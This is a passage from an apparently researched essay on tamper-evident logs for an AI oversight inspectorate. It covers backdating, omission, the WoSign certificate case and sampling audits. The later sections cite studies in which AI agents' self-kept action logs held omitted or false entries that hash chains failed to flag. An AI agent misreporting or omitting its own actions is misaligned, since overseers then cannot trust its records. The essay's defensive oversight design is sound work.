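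The inspectorate could cheat here because 8 is easily recognized as 2³, and anyone who knows that exponent can work out the second salt. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to find the exponent on an ordinary computer, provided that whoever chose *g* and *h* did so without learning it. A large quantum computer could find it, as could anyone who broke the underlying mathematics in some other way. Many Pedersen commitments use the same kind of elliptic curves that are now under suspicion. If the exponent were found, the secret would stay safe, but the inspectorate could use the exponent to open its old commitments to any value it liked.

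Unconditional hiding makes sense for records that stay sensitive for decades. The inspectorate can renew binding by adding stronger commitments before the old ones fail, but it can't renew hiding this way because it can't recall old commitments that other people have copied. Goldwasser and Park designed their log to protect its records unconditionally, and Frankle and colleagues argue that such a guarantee might persuade cautious institutions like courts to take part.

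Their own prototype offers weaker guarantees because it uses salted SHA-256 hashes, for which neither property is unconditional, though no practical attack on either is known. SAMPL uses Pedersen commitments only for its encryption keys, and posts the encrypted surveillance order to the public log. Anyone who later broke the cipher or stole a key could read the order from an old copy of the log. For long-lived secrets, it is better to publish only a commitment and keep the text elsewhere.

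Unconditional hiding does not protect the decisions if the salts are stolen. A thief who copied only the inspectorate's list of salts could recover each decision with 36,500 guesses.

### What the number and timing of entries reveal

Even a perfect commitment shows that something happened at a particular time. Frankle and colleagues give the example of a judge in a district with little crime. If that judge posts a commitment, a local gang may guess that the police are watching it and change its behaviour.

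Adding even a short description to an entry reveals much more. One entry in the *List of Docket Numbers* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington) for the first half of 2022 gives the type of surveillance, the number of accounts (one), the main offence under investigation (conspiracy) and the time of entry to the second, though it doesn't name the target. The case number dates from 2021, so investigators had probably been to court about this suspect before. A suspect who read the entry during the investigation might well recognise the case.

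Observers could infer more from an inspectorate's log than from that of a court system with tens of thousands of orders, because the inspectorate would deal with few developers. If the log gained an entry on Tuesday and one of those developers announced a huge training run on Thursday, most observers would guess that the entry was an exemption.

The inspectorate could publish its entries in batches, for example on the last day of each month, so that observers would know only the month of each decision. But until the batch appears, nobody outside has a fingerprint of the register, so an official could rewrite a decision made on the 3rd as late as the 30th without being detected. A weekly batch would leave much less time for tampering and still hide the day of each decision.

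A longer delay protects ongoing work better. Smith told Grits for Breakfast (2013), a Texas blog on criminal justice, that he sealed location-tracking orders for 180 days and that very few, if any, needed to stay secret for more than a year. For the inspectorate, the equivalent might be the time a developer needs to fix a security hole. But nobody can challenge a bad decision during the delay, and a six-month exemption may expire before it becomes public.

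The inspectorate could post commitments every week but wait a year before adding each decision's type and legal grounds. The commitments would bind it to its text almost immediately, and outsiders would learn the details only once they were harmless.

Frankle and colleagues suggest hiding who made an entry as well as its contents. An appeal court could post entries on behalf of all the judges below it, or judges could use group signatures, which prove that some member of a group signed without revealing which one. Either method would prevent the public from identifying a judge who repeatedly forgets to unseal orders.

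None of these measures hides the number of entries. To hide it, the inspectorate would need to add dummy entries, like the fake updates that a messaging service can add to its key log. If it published exactly ten commitments every Friday, outsiders could not tell a busy week from a quiet one. In a week with three decisions, the other seven commitments would be dummies, and in a week with twelve, two decisions would have to wait.

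Dummy entries make the log harder to use as evidence. Parliament could no longer count the inspectorate's decisions by counting entries. An official who did not want to open an entry might claim that it was a dummy, and the inspectorate could use the extra entries to store contradictory decisions until it knew which one it needed. A rule that the inspectorate must eventually open every dummy would expose false claims, but it would also reveal which weeks had been busy.

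Pedersen commitments offer a way to restore the count. The inspectorate attaches one to each entry, with *m* = 1 for a real decision and *m* = 0 for a dummy. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their hidden numbers:

(gᵃ × hʳ) × (gᵇ × hˢ) = gᵃ⁺ᵇ × hʳ⁺ˢ.

At the end of the year, anyone can multiply all 520 commitments together, and the inspectorate opens only the product. If it opens to 140, the inspectorate made 140 real decisions, and nobody learns which entries they were. The inspectorate must also prove in zero knowledge that each hidden number is 0 or 1, because a single −5 would cancel out five real decisions in the total. If it marked a real exemption as a dummy to lower the count, the developer would find out when checking the entry, and a court would see the false mark if the developer tried to rely on the exemption.

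## Backdating and what a log proves about dates

A commitment fixes the text of a decision, but readers have only the inspectorate's word that the date written in it is correct. Signing the date does not help, because the inspectorate can sign any date it likes. NIST warns in its guidance on signatures that a signing time inside a signed message provides no assurance unless readers have some other reason to trust that time.

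Backdating means giving a record a date earlier than the day it was made. To catch it, an outsider has to separate the claim that a record existed by a certain time from the claim that it did not exist before a certain time. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explain what each claim requires. To show that a document existed by Tuesday, its author must use it to cause an event that others can observe on Tuesday. Showing that it did not exist before Tuesday requires putting something in it that nobody could have predicted before then.

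A tree head that witnesses signed on 20 March proves that every entry it covers existed by then. The date has to come from the witnesses, because an inspectorate that runs its own log could put a false date on the tree head as well as on the entries. Each witness should therefore include the time in its signature.

### Linked time-stamps and a newspaper

This method is older than Certificate Transparency. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted inventors to be able to prove when they had written down an idea, even if the service that stamped their documents was dishonest. In their design, a client sends the service the hash of a document, *y*. The service replies to the *n*th request with a signed certificate:

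Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here *t* is the time, *id* identifies the client, and *L* links the certificate to the one before it. The service also tells each client who made the next request. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other clients already hold. To postdate it, the service would need the hashes of requests it had not yet received.

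The only fraud left is to invent a chain of certificates so long that anyone checking it would give up. To prevent this, Bayer and colleagues proposed combining the hashes in a tree and printing the root in a newspaper advertisement every day. Libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has run a chain based on these ideas since 1995 and prints its hashes in The New York Times. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* notes that a customer can check a document against the printed value without the company's help. That check relies on hashes, not signatures, so it would still work if P-256 were broken.

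Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service, in which the document's hash selects *k* people at random to sign and date it. If a fraction *ε* of the population is dishonest, a forger has to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ versions of the document before one selects only accomplices. With half the population dishonest and 100 signers, that is 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. An inspectorate with ten witnesses cannot use this method, but an issuer still should not choose which witnesses date a particular record, because the issuer could choose accomplices.

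Stamping works best as a routine. A company that stamps every document on the day it is written cannot change the incriminating ones later, when it learns which they are. An inspectorate that logged every decision promptly would likewise be unable to change its records after an accident. But Haber and Stornetta warn that a document may be years old before anyone stamps it, so in general a stamp is evidence only against backdating.

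### Values that nobody could predict

To support the second claim, the record needs to contain fresh public information. The traditional choice is a newspaper report of an unexpected event. A more convenient source is a randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers. Each output of the beacon that NIST specifies contains 512 new random bits, the time, and a hash that links it to earlier outputs.

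If an inspector's report on a visit of 10 March contains the beacon's value from that morning, the inspector cannot have finished the report before then. The inspector could still have drafted most of the text in advance, or never made the visit. The inspector could also have finished the report later, say on 20 March, by copying the old value from the beacon's archive. But if a witnessed tree head of 11 March covers the report, the inspector must have finished it between the morning of the 10th and that tree head. Abadi, Ciampi and colleagues, in *Timed Signatures and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, note that no known scheme can do better than such an interval.

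Readers also have to trust the beacon. *PQC Evidence Records* (Alhemeiri, 2026), which drafts a format combining beacon values with log proofs, reports that on 5 September 2026 the NIST beacon published outputs whose signatures matched neither its new key nor its old one. The beacon signs with RSA, so an attacker who broke RSA could forge outputs for any date. Alhemeiri advises keeping an independent copy of the beacon's hash chain. A court that expected to question an inspectorate's dates could also send the inspectorate its own random number to include.

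An honest inspectorate could show that it had not backdated a record by proving that the record existed by its stated date. An accuser needs to prove that the record was made later. For example, a record dated 1 March must be backdated if it contains a value created on 18 March. Few forgers would willingly include such a value, but WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, did so because Chrome gave it a reason to.

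### WoSign's busy Sunday

From 1 January 2016, industry rules barred certificate authorities from signing new certificates with SHA-1, a hash function that was becoming less secure. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date in each certificate. The authority chooses that date, and the cryptography does not tie it to the day of signing.

The case began with another authority, StartCom. Wilson's *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date* reproduces a warning that Christiaan Ottow posted on Mozilla's forum on 1 July 2016. A customer could get a certificate signed by WoSign instead of StartCom by changing one parameter in a request to StartCom's automated service. A researcher who tried this received two SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015.

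Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* reports that investigators searching public archives of certificates found 62 SHA-1 certificates from WoSign dated the same Sunday. All came from a template that seemed to require an employee's approval. Nearly all of WoSign's other certificates from this template were dated on Chinese working days during office hours, with a visible dip for lunch, but the times on the 62 were spread over the full 24 hours. Mozilla thought it much more likely that WoSign had backdated them than that its staff had worked around the clock that Sunday.

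This evidence was circumstantial, but six of the certificates contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists three timestamps from 31 December and one each from 4, 5 and 18 January. An authority needs the timestamp before it can sign the certificate, so the log's signed timestamp sets the earliest possible signing date, as a beacon value does. WoSign therefore cannot have signed the certificate with the latest timestamp before 18 January, four weeks after its stated date. The three certificates with timestamps from 31 December also had false dates, though SHA-1 was still allowed on that day.

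Mozilla checked whether ordinary delays could explain the gaps. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of the same type with timestamps. In most, the two dates were less than three hours apart. Apart from the six, the gap was never more than 51 hours, and WoSign attributed the longer delays to a failed connection with Google's logs. The gaps in the six ranged from 10 to 28 days.

The logs proved backdating only for these six, which were extended validation certificates and needed timestamps to get special treatment in Chrome. WoSign had no such reason to put timestamps in the other 56, so the case against those depended on the pattern.

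A certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company, strengthened the case. Tyro's old SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016, and a new one appeared in a log the next day. StartCom had issued it and dated it 20 December 2015, when its website was closed for an upgrade. The log entry proved only that the certificate existed by 8 June, which was consistent with the stated date. But Tyro had never used StartCom, and the stated date would mean that it had ordered the certificate six months early. Mozilla concluded that StartCom had backdated the certificate to help Tyro avoid the public procedure for exceptions to the SHA-1 ban. Mozilla also established that WoSign had owned StartCom since November 2015 and had not disclosed this.

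WoSign at first blamed a software bug for the six certificates with timestamps and insisted that nearly all the rest were genuine. In October it admitted to 64 backdated certificates, including two for Tyro that its chief executive had approved. It said some were deliberate and others were caused by bugs.

On 24 October, Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would refuse certificates from either company with a start date after 21 October. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's failures. Google was stricter about older certificates. Whalley's *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) explains that Chrome would accept them for a time only if they met its logging policy or belonged to known customers. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates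 from Firefox 58* (2017) scheduled removing all of both companies' roots for January 2018.

Mozilla's first sanction was weak because it relied on the same date that WoSign had falsified. Its only deterrent was a threat to end all trust immediately if it found more backdating. Closure's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) describes a better method that browsers now have. Chrome accepts a distrusted authority's certificate only if it has a log timestamp from before the cut-off, whatever start date the authority wrote. Google used this method against GLOBALTRUST and Entrust. A log operator could still help an authority backdate a certificate by signing a false timestamp, but browsers could require every timestamp in the certificate to predate the cut-off, so that several operators would have to sign false timestamps.

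### An exemption that appears late

Suppose the inspectorate must log each decision within two days, and witnesses sign a tree head every day. A developer called Acme exceeds the legal limit on 10 March. When challenged, it produces an exemption dated 1 March, which is entry 213 in the log. The tree head signed on 19 March covers 212 entries, and the one signed on 20 March covers 213.

```
 1 March        3 March        10 March       19 March       20 March
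 stated date    deadline for   Acme exceeds   212 entries    213 entries
 of exemption   logging        the limit      (not there)    (there)
```

An outsider can conclude that the exemption existed by 20 March and that the inspectorate added it to the log after the tree head of 19 March. Either the stated date is true and the inspectorate missed its deadline by 17 days, or the date is false and the inspectorate backdated the exemption. The exemption and the two tree heads therefore prove that the inspectorate broke a rule, but not which one.

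Several innocent explanations remain. An official may have signed the exemption on 1 March and forgotten to log it, or the logging software may have failed. A committee may have made the decision on 1 March and a clerk written it up on the 19th. The date might also be the day the exemption was meant to take effect. A wrong clock could explain a few hours but hardly a gap this long. Certificate authorities often set a certificate's start time an hour early so that visitors with slow clocks don't see an error, and Mozilla tolerates small adjustments like this for technical reasons.

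The outsider can test some of these explanations, as Mozilla did with WoSign's delays. A software failure is unlikely if the inspectorate logged a dozen other decisions between 3 and 19 March, but much more plausible if several decisions from early March all appeared on the 20th. Acme could clear the inspectorate of backdating by showing that an independent service had timestamped Acme's copy of the exemption on 2 March. A beacon value from 18 March inside the exemption would prove that it was backdated. A value from 1 March would not show either way, because a forger would choose that value.

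### Committing to both answers

A dishonest record can also have an accurate date. Suppose that on 1 April the inspectorate logs two salted commitments about Acme's next application, one to "granted" and one to "refused". Outsiders cannot tell what either contains, or that both concern Acme. If the training run causes an accident in July, the inspectorate opens the refusal and blames Acme for going ahead. If the run is a success, it opens the grant. Either way, it can prove that the decision it opened existed by 1 April, but the proof does not show that this was the only decision.

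One remedy is modeled on the laboratory notebooks that Haber and Stornetta took as their starting point. The notebooks' pages are numbered and none is left blank, so if a scientist wrote opposite results on two pages, a reader could find both. The inspectorate could similarly number each application in a public sequence as it arrives, give the developer a signed receipt with that number, and log only one decision under it. A prefix tree, like those used in key transparency, can hold only one entry under each number.

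The inspectorate could still invent a second case for the same application and record the opposite decision there. So it must also be required to open every entry by a fixed date, to a court if the text must stay secret. The court would then find both decisions, as long as it did not accept a lost salt as an excuse for leaving an entry unopened. If the inspectorate changes its mind, it can start a new case that cites the old one.

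The duty exposes the contradiction only when the opening date arrives, which may be a year after the accident. The receipt works sooner, because a court can ignore any decision filed under a different number. The receipt would not help if Acme were part of the scheme and had collected two of them.

### Backdating within the permitted delay

Suppose Acme exceeds the limit on Monday. On Tuesday an official writes an exemption, dates it Sunday and logs it immediately. The entry appears within two days of its stated date, so it passes every check. A permitted delay of two days allows the inspectorate to backdate by up to two days, and no proof from the log can date an entry more precisely than that.

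Certificate logs have the same limit, because an operator could backdate a timestamp by almost the whole merge delay and still add the certificate on time. The delay for static logs is now one minute, though Google's *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs* originally proposed ten seconds.

Executives' stock options provide evidence that shorter delays matter in practice. An option usually lets an executive buy shares at the price on the day the company grants it, so a company can enrich its executives by backdating the grant to a day when the price was low. Share prices tended to rise suspiciously soon after the stated grant dates. In August 2002, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring executives to report grants within two business days. Heron and Lie (2007), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock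 option grants?*, found that the pattern then became much weaker. It vanished for grants reported within one day, and tended to be stronger the later the grant was reported. Backdating would produce this result, since a grant backdated by three weeks is reported at least three weeks after its stated date. But the rule did not stop companies from reporting late, and some evidently continued to backdate.

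The inspectorate could shorten its delay to an hour, but its staff would then accidentally miss more deadlines, and each miss would look like possible fraud. It would also have to publish tree heads at least hourly, even when it had nothing to add. With 200 decisions a year, new entries would arrive about 44 hours apart on average, so neighbouring entries alone would date a decision only roughly.

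A simpler solution is for the law to provide that an exemption takes effect only when a witnessed tree head covers it, whatever date the official writes on it. Chrome similarly relies on log timestamps when it cuts off a certificate authority. Acme's exemption would protect it only from 20 March, so its breach on 10 March would remain a breach. An honest developer would have to wait for the next tree head before starting a training run, but that delay is small if the run takes months.

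## Omission and the conditions for noticing it

Outsiders can catch a backdated or altered record because it conflicts with something they already hold, such as an old tree head. Omission is harder to detect because a log holds evidence only about its entries. If an official grants an exemption by telephone and nobody enters it, outsiders have no record to check against what they hold.

No test that reads only a log can confirm that the log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this for the logs that AI agents keep of their own actions, and the argument also applies to an inspectorate. Suppose an inspectorate grants nine exemptions in a quarter and logs all nine. Now suppose it grants ten and logs the same nine. The entries, hashes, tree heads and witnesses' signatures are identical in both cases, so a test that reads only the log must give the same answer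 in both. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Entries can also go missing by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested software that decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as issuing a refund, and records each decision in a hash chain. In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm each record before saving it to disk, then crashed it five times. The crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the agents' software had already received. Every chain still passed verification, because a chain that loses its newest entries is shorter but still valid.

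Frankle and colleagues concede that agreement between a log and real events "cannot be enforced using technological means alone". In their log of surveillance orders, the agency and the company can each see whether the other has posted what it should. Each has some reason to report the other, since silence might look like complicity. But if the two collude, they can post nothing, or post false entries that agree with one another. Frankle and colleagues leave this case to the courts, where the judge should check that the log contains the right entries when prosecutors offer the data as evidence. If a company had helped the Brooklyn prosecutor who eavesdropped on a love interest, this check would not have stopped the eavesdropping, because a prosecutor who spies for personal reasons is unlikely to offer the recordings in court.

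### Who could know

Whether anyone can detect an omission depends on who holds evidence of the missing act.

| What is missing | Who can detect it | When |
|---|---|---|
| An entry that somebody submitted and the log operator dropped | The submitter, who has a signed receipt | When the time allowed for adding it runs out |
| An act that affected another party | That party | When it looks for the entry |
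| A duty that nobody performed | Anyone who knows the deadline | When the deadline passes |
| The text of a sealed record that should be open | Anyone who can see the expiry date | On the expiry date |
| An act known only to people who want it hidden | Nobody, from the log alone | If somebody talks, relies on the act or leaves traces elsewhere |

A dropped entry is the easiest omission to prove. Suppose Acme reports a security breach to the inspectorate and gets a signed receipt promising an entry within two days. If the entry never appears, the receipt proves that the inspectorate broke its promise, as a signed timestamp does in Certificate Transparency. But as Treitz and Künnemann point out, monitors who have never seen the receipt miss the omission, so Acme has to show it to somebody.

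A developer also knows when inspectors have visited and what the inspectors said. It would probably complain if a finding in its favour were missing from the register, but not if a serious fault were missing. Evidence from an affected party is therefore most reliable when the omission harms that party.

An annual inspection that never took place affects nobody in particular and produces no documents. The only evidence of the omission is an earlier statement that the inspection was due. A sealed decision is easier to follow up because its expiry date is already public, though only a court or another authority can make the inspectorate open it.

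The exemption granted by telephone belongs in the last row if Acme wanted it kept secret. No single remedy covers all five cases, and each depends on a condition that the log cannot guarantee.

### Giving unlogged acts no legal effect

A rule that an exemption has no effect until it is in the log would discourage omission as well as backdating. Greece has a similar rule under its 2010 *Law on Transparency Clarity Program*, which requires public bodies to put many kinds of decision online. Unless a decision has to appear in the official gazette, officials may not carry it out until they have uploaded it. OECD OPSI's *Di@vgeia*, a web page describing the Greek portal, reports that each upload receives a unique number and that public bodies uploaded 31 million acts in ten years. Since January 2011, public contracts in Slovakia have had to be published to be valid, according to *The Global Impact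 of Open Data*, a series of case studies.

The rule also has to settle which text is binding if the uploaded version differs from the original. The Greek law of 2010 gave priority to the original, whereas OPSI's later description gives priority to the upload. An inspectorate's log would need to give priority to the upload, because otherwise an official could log a narrow exemption and give Acme a broader one.

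Governments have tried this with treaties, with less success. Under the League of Nations Covenant, a treaty between members was not binding until they registered it, as *Legal Effect of Unregistered Treaties in Practice* explains. The United Nations Charter has a weaker penalty. According to the UN Office of Legal Affairs' *Note by the Secretariat* (1998), a party to an unregistered treaty may not invoke it before any UN body. *Theory and practice of treaty registration* (1957) found no case in which a UN body had imposed this penalty or a party had asked it to. The International Court of Justice had acted on several unregistered agreements by which states submitted disputes to it.

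The rule therefore works only if somebody raises the point, a court applies the rule, and the people involved need the act to have legal effect. Acme needs a valid exemption if another government can take it to court for exceeding the limit, but if only the inspectorate can enforce the limit, a private promise from the inspectorate not to enforce it serves Acme just as well. The inspectorate should therefore not be the only body with the power to enforce the limit.

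Shaw's software applies the same principle automatically. It saves each decision to disk before announcing it, and returns an error if it cannot. Shaw interfered with it in 13 ways, including crashes, network failures and full disks, over 70 runs and about 156,000 requests. Every decision that reached a client was in the record. The record also contained decisions on 287 requests that never got an answer, so an entry showed the software's decision but did not establish what the agent had done. An inspectorate's log would have the same limitation, since Acme might obtain an exemption and never start the training run.

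Such a system also needs a rule for when the log is unavailable. Shaw's software can either block the action or let it go ahead and record that it ran without a decision. Blocking is usually the better choice for an inspectorate, because developers can tolerate a short delay.

### Two logs of the same act

The inspectorate and the developer could each keep a log, so that hiding an act would require omitting it from both. Zhao suggests checking each log for entries missing from the other. An entry found only in the inspectorate's log may describe a visit that never happened, while one found only in the developer's may record a visit that the inspectorate left out.

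American wiretaps show what happens when two sets of records can't be matched in detail. *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up* (Gidari, 2016) points out that the federal courts' administrative office reported 3,554 wiretaps for 2014, while the four largest telephone carriers reported 10,712. Just Security's *The Government's Wiretap Orders Still Don't Add Up* lists possible innocent explanations: the courts counted wiretaps that ended during the year while the carriers counted those they carried out, the courts may have left out extensions, and several carriers may have counted the same order. Gidari found none of these explanations sufficient, and the gap grew the following year.

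When The Markup published *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight* in 2021, critics had been complaining about the official wiretap figures for at least 15 years. The problem remains. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 wiretaps, but includes only those "reported properly". Comparing the courts' total with the carriers' total can show that orders may be missing, but not which ones. If the court and the carrier both recorded the same ID number for each order, anyone with access to both lists could find the orders that appear on only one.

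A discrepancy between an agent's log and another system's records can have an innocent explanation. In Zhao's example, a company's mail system records four messages from an AI agent's account, while the agent's log contains three. The agent may have left one out, or a person may have sent it from the same account. An auditor could tell which happened only if the mail system recorded which program sent each message.

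Double logging assumes that the two parties will not agree to omit the same act. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events two incomplete lists have both missed, using a method called capture-recapture. Suppose the inspectorate's log lists 160 visits, the developers' logs list 150, and 120 visits appear in both. The developers have recorded 120 of the inspectorate's 160, or 75%. If they recorded the same share of all visits, their 150 must be 75% of the total:

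150 ÷ 0.75 = 200.

The two lists together contain 160 + 150 − 120 = 190 different visits, so about ten are missing from both.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried a version of this on the actions of AI agents. In a live test, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the programs that passed records to the logs. The method estimated a range for the true number of actions, and that range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro had discarded another 23 runs. If those count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300 runs, which is too close to the 90% target to show that the method met it.

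The method assumes that omissions from one list are independent of omissions from the other. In a simulation, Theodoro made losses a fifth more likely for actions that one of the logs could not record. The range then contained the true value only 19% of the time, though it was hardly any wider and looked just as trustworthy. Collusion links omissions much more strongly, so the method could not estimate how many exemptions the inspectorate and Acme had agreed to hide, though it could estimate how many visits careless clerks had forgotten to record.

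### Case numbers and schedules

If every case gets the next number in a sequence, a deleted or hidden case leaves a gap. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) used such gaps to find secret cases in a federal court in Washington. In *Finding hidden dockets*, RCFP reports that its staff searched the public list and found 469 criminal and 65 civil cases missing over five years. A clerk entered about a dozen of the missing numbers in his computer and confirmed that those cases existed and were sealed. According to RCFP's *Disappearing dockets*, ordinary sealed cases still had numbers on the public list, but searching for gaps was the only way to find cases the court had kept off it entirely.

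Researchers still use this method. *Doxing the Docket* (2026) used gaps in case numbers to identify sealed federal cases and found that about a fifth of criminal cases had been sealed at some point, but only briefly. Courts rarely sealed civil cases, but when they did, the cases could stay secret indefinitely.

A gap in a numbered sequence does not show why a number is missing. For *Sealed Cases in Federal Courts*, a U.S. Courts study of cases filed in 2006, researchers asked court clerks to account for every case number that seemed to be missing. An inspectorate could avoid such inquiries by logging a short entry that gives the reason for each number it cancels.

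Gaps in the numbering reveal an omitted case only if it received a number. In one of Theodoro's simulations, 5% of actions bypassed the numbering program, and an estimate based on gaps was right in only 0.2% of trials. Numbering every application on arrival would reduce this risk and also guard against contradictory decisions, but an exemption granted by telephone without an application would still leave no gap.

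A logged schedule can expose duties that nobody performs. In January, the inspectorate could log a list of the developers it must visit by the end of December. If a visit report is missing after that deadline, anyone can see that the inspectorate either missed the visit or failed to record it. The inspectorate can keep surprise visits secret by logging cryptographic commitments to the planned dates and opening them afterwards. However, the schedule has to be complete, and the inspectorate could still log a report of a visit that never took place. Requiring the developer to sign each report would make that harder, unless the developer was willing to sign a false report to avoid inspection.

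### Proving that there is no entry

If Acme claims to have an exemption and the inspectorate cannot find one in an ordinary database, a court has to trust the inspectorate's search. With a prefix tree, as in key transparency, the inspectorate can prove that the log has no exemption under Acme's company number. A proof of absence also helps a developer whose report the inspectorate dropped, since the proof and its receipt for the report together take up only a few kilobytes.

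The proof shows that the log has no such entry, but an official may still have granted an exemption without logging it. In another of Zhao's examples, an AI agent sends an email that needs a person's approval, and the approval records for that hour have been lost. Zhao concludes that nobody can tell whether the agent broke the rule, because the approval may have existed. The no-legal-effect rule removes this uncertainty for exemptions. If an unlogged exemption is void, a court that receives a proof of absence knows that Acme had no valid exemption, whatever an official may have said.

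### Drawing files at random

Outside inspectors could look for omissions by comparing a random sample of files with the log, but the files must come from another source. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling for company auditors, explains that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, they can start with shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. For exemptions, the equivalent would be developers' records of large training runs. If a run exceeded the limit and the log contains no exemption for it, either the developer broke the limit or the inspectorate failed to log an exemption.

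Suppose there are 200 files, ten of which have no entry in the log, and the inspectors draw 20. The probability that the first file has an entry is 190/200. If it does, 189 of the remaining 199 files have entries, and so on. The probability that all 20 have entries is

190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 ≈ 0.34.

The inspectors therefore have a 66% chance of finding at least one omission. Larger samples improve the odds, but a single hidden exemption is still likely to escape:

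| Files drawn from 200 | Chance of finding an omission if 10 are missing | Chance if 1 is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 10% |
| 40 | 90% | 20% |
| 51 | 95% | 26% |

Repeating the check also helps. If ten of 200 records went missing every year and inspectors drew 20 files each year, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one omission within three years.

These figures assume that the inspectorate can't predict or influence which files are chosen. It could first log a commitment to a numbered list of all the files, and the inspectors could then choose from the list using the next day's value from a randomness beacon. The figures also assume that a file exists. A conversation that left no document can't be in the sample, but the training run that followed from it can be if the inspectors start with the developers' computing records.

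### Signed statements that the register is complete

Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, proposes that organisations regularly sign a statement of what their register covers. Reilly submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual draft in August 2026, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It concerns companies that keep registers of the AI systems they use, but an inspectorate could adopt the idea.

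Each statement would have to contain:

- the departments and activities that the register is supposed to cover
- how the organisation looks for unregistered systems, such as by checking expenses or network traffic
- the period covered
- any gaps the organisation knows about
- the number of active systems in the register, and the register's fingerprint at that point
- the post held by whoever is responsible for the statement.

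Reilly recommends a statement at least every quarter and requires one whenever the register's scope changes. An organisation may admit that it relies only on its staff to report systems, and readers should then allow for that weakness.

Reilly acknowledges that this does not solve omission, since a determined liar can sign a false statement. But the lie then has a date and a person responsible for it. Suppose the inspectorate signs a statement on 1 July that it granted nine exemptions between April and June, all of them in the register. In October a tenth comes to light, signed in May. Without the statement, the inspectorate might say that the register was never meant to include such exemptions, or that the clerks were still catching up. Because it signed one, a court can ask the responsible official what was done to check the figure of nine.

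One genuine exemption is enough to disprove the statement, but by Zhao's argument nothing in the register can confirm it. The statement deters omission only if evidence might emerge later and signing a false statement carries a penalty. An official may also sign a false statement in good faith because colleagues concealed the exemption, so the description of how the inspectorate searched for omissions matters as much as the number. In the draft, Reilly asks for the responsible person's post but not their name, so an inspectorate would need to record separately who held that post on the date of each statement.

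### Decisions that move to conversation

Strict logging may encourage officials to decide important matters in conversation. An official who knows that a rival government will later read an entry may discuss the matter by phone instead. The Greek figures do not show whether this happens, because the 31 million uploads exclude any decisions that officials kept off the portal.

The best reply is that a conversation cannot exempt a developer if only logged exemptions are valid. Acme is about to spend heavily on a training run. It needs protection that will survive a change of director at the inspectorate or a lawsuit by another government, and its lawyers would not rely on a telephone call. The rule gives the developer, who might otherwise have kept quiet, a reason to insist on a log entry.

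This reply fails if secret decisions are exempt from the rule. The Greek law makes exceptions for state and company secrets, and an inspectorate could claim that these cover most of its work. It would need such an exception less if it could log a cryptographic commitment to a decision instead of the text. The duty to log could also be limited to decisions, visits and findings, so that officials could discuss a case freely beforehand and would have less reason to avoid writing things down.

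The reply is weakest when the favour is to do nothing. An official might tell Acme over lunch that nobody will look closely at its next training run. This gives Acme no legal protection, but it may not need any if no other authority is likely to investigate. A schedule would expose a cancelled visit, and outside inspectors might come across the run in Acme's computing records. But if an inspector makes the planned visit and deliberately overlooks a breach, the log will contain every entry it should.

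## A log for an AI oversight body, worked through

### Logs of what developers do

Researchers who want better records of AI development have mostly proposed logging the conduct of developers and their systems. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running, how the bank had configured it and who had approved it, but that information is often scattered across email threads and software tools. Ojewale and colleagues would put it in a single log of both technical events, such as the start of a training run, and human decisions. Anyone who approves a model for release or temporarily waives a standard safety control would make an entry giving their reasons and any conditions.

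A waiver inside a company is much like an exemption from an inspectorate, so inspectors would find such a log useful. But Ojewale and colleagues overstate what their prototype can prove. It links its entries in a hash chain, and they write that an auditor can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log by recomputing the chain. That is true only if someone outside the company holds a recent hash. Otherwise, anyone who can write to the file can change an entry and recompute every later hash, or delete the newest entries. They mention outside timestamps and a ledger run by a neutral party as stronger options, and an inspectorate should insist on one of these.

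Other proposals cover AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests an append-only ledger of agents' decisions, so that overseers can trace a harmful outcome back to its cause. *Right to History* (2026) applies the Merkle trees of Certificate Transparency to agents' actions on a computer. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) focuses on saving each policy decision reliably, and describes its design as a local source of evidence.

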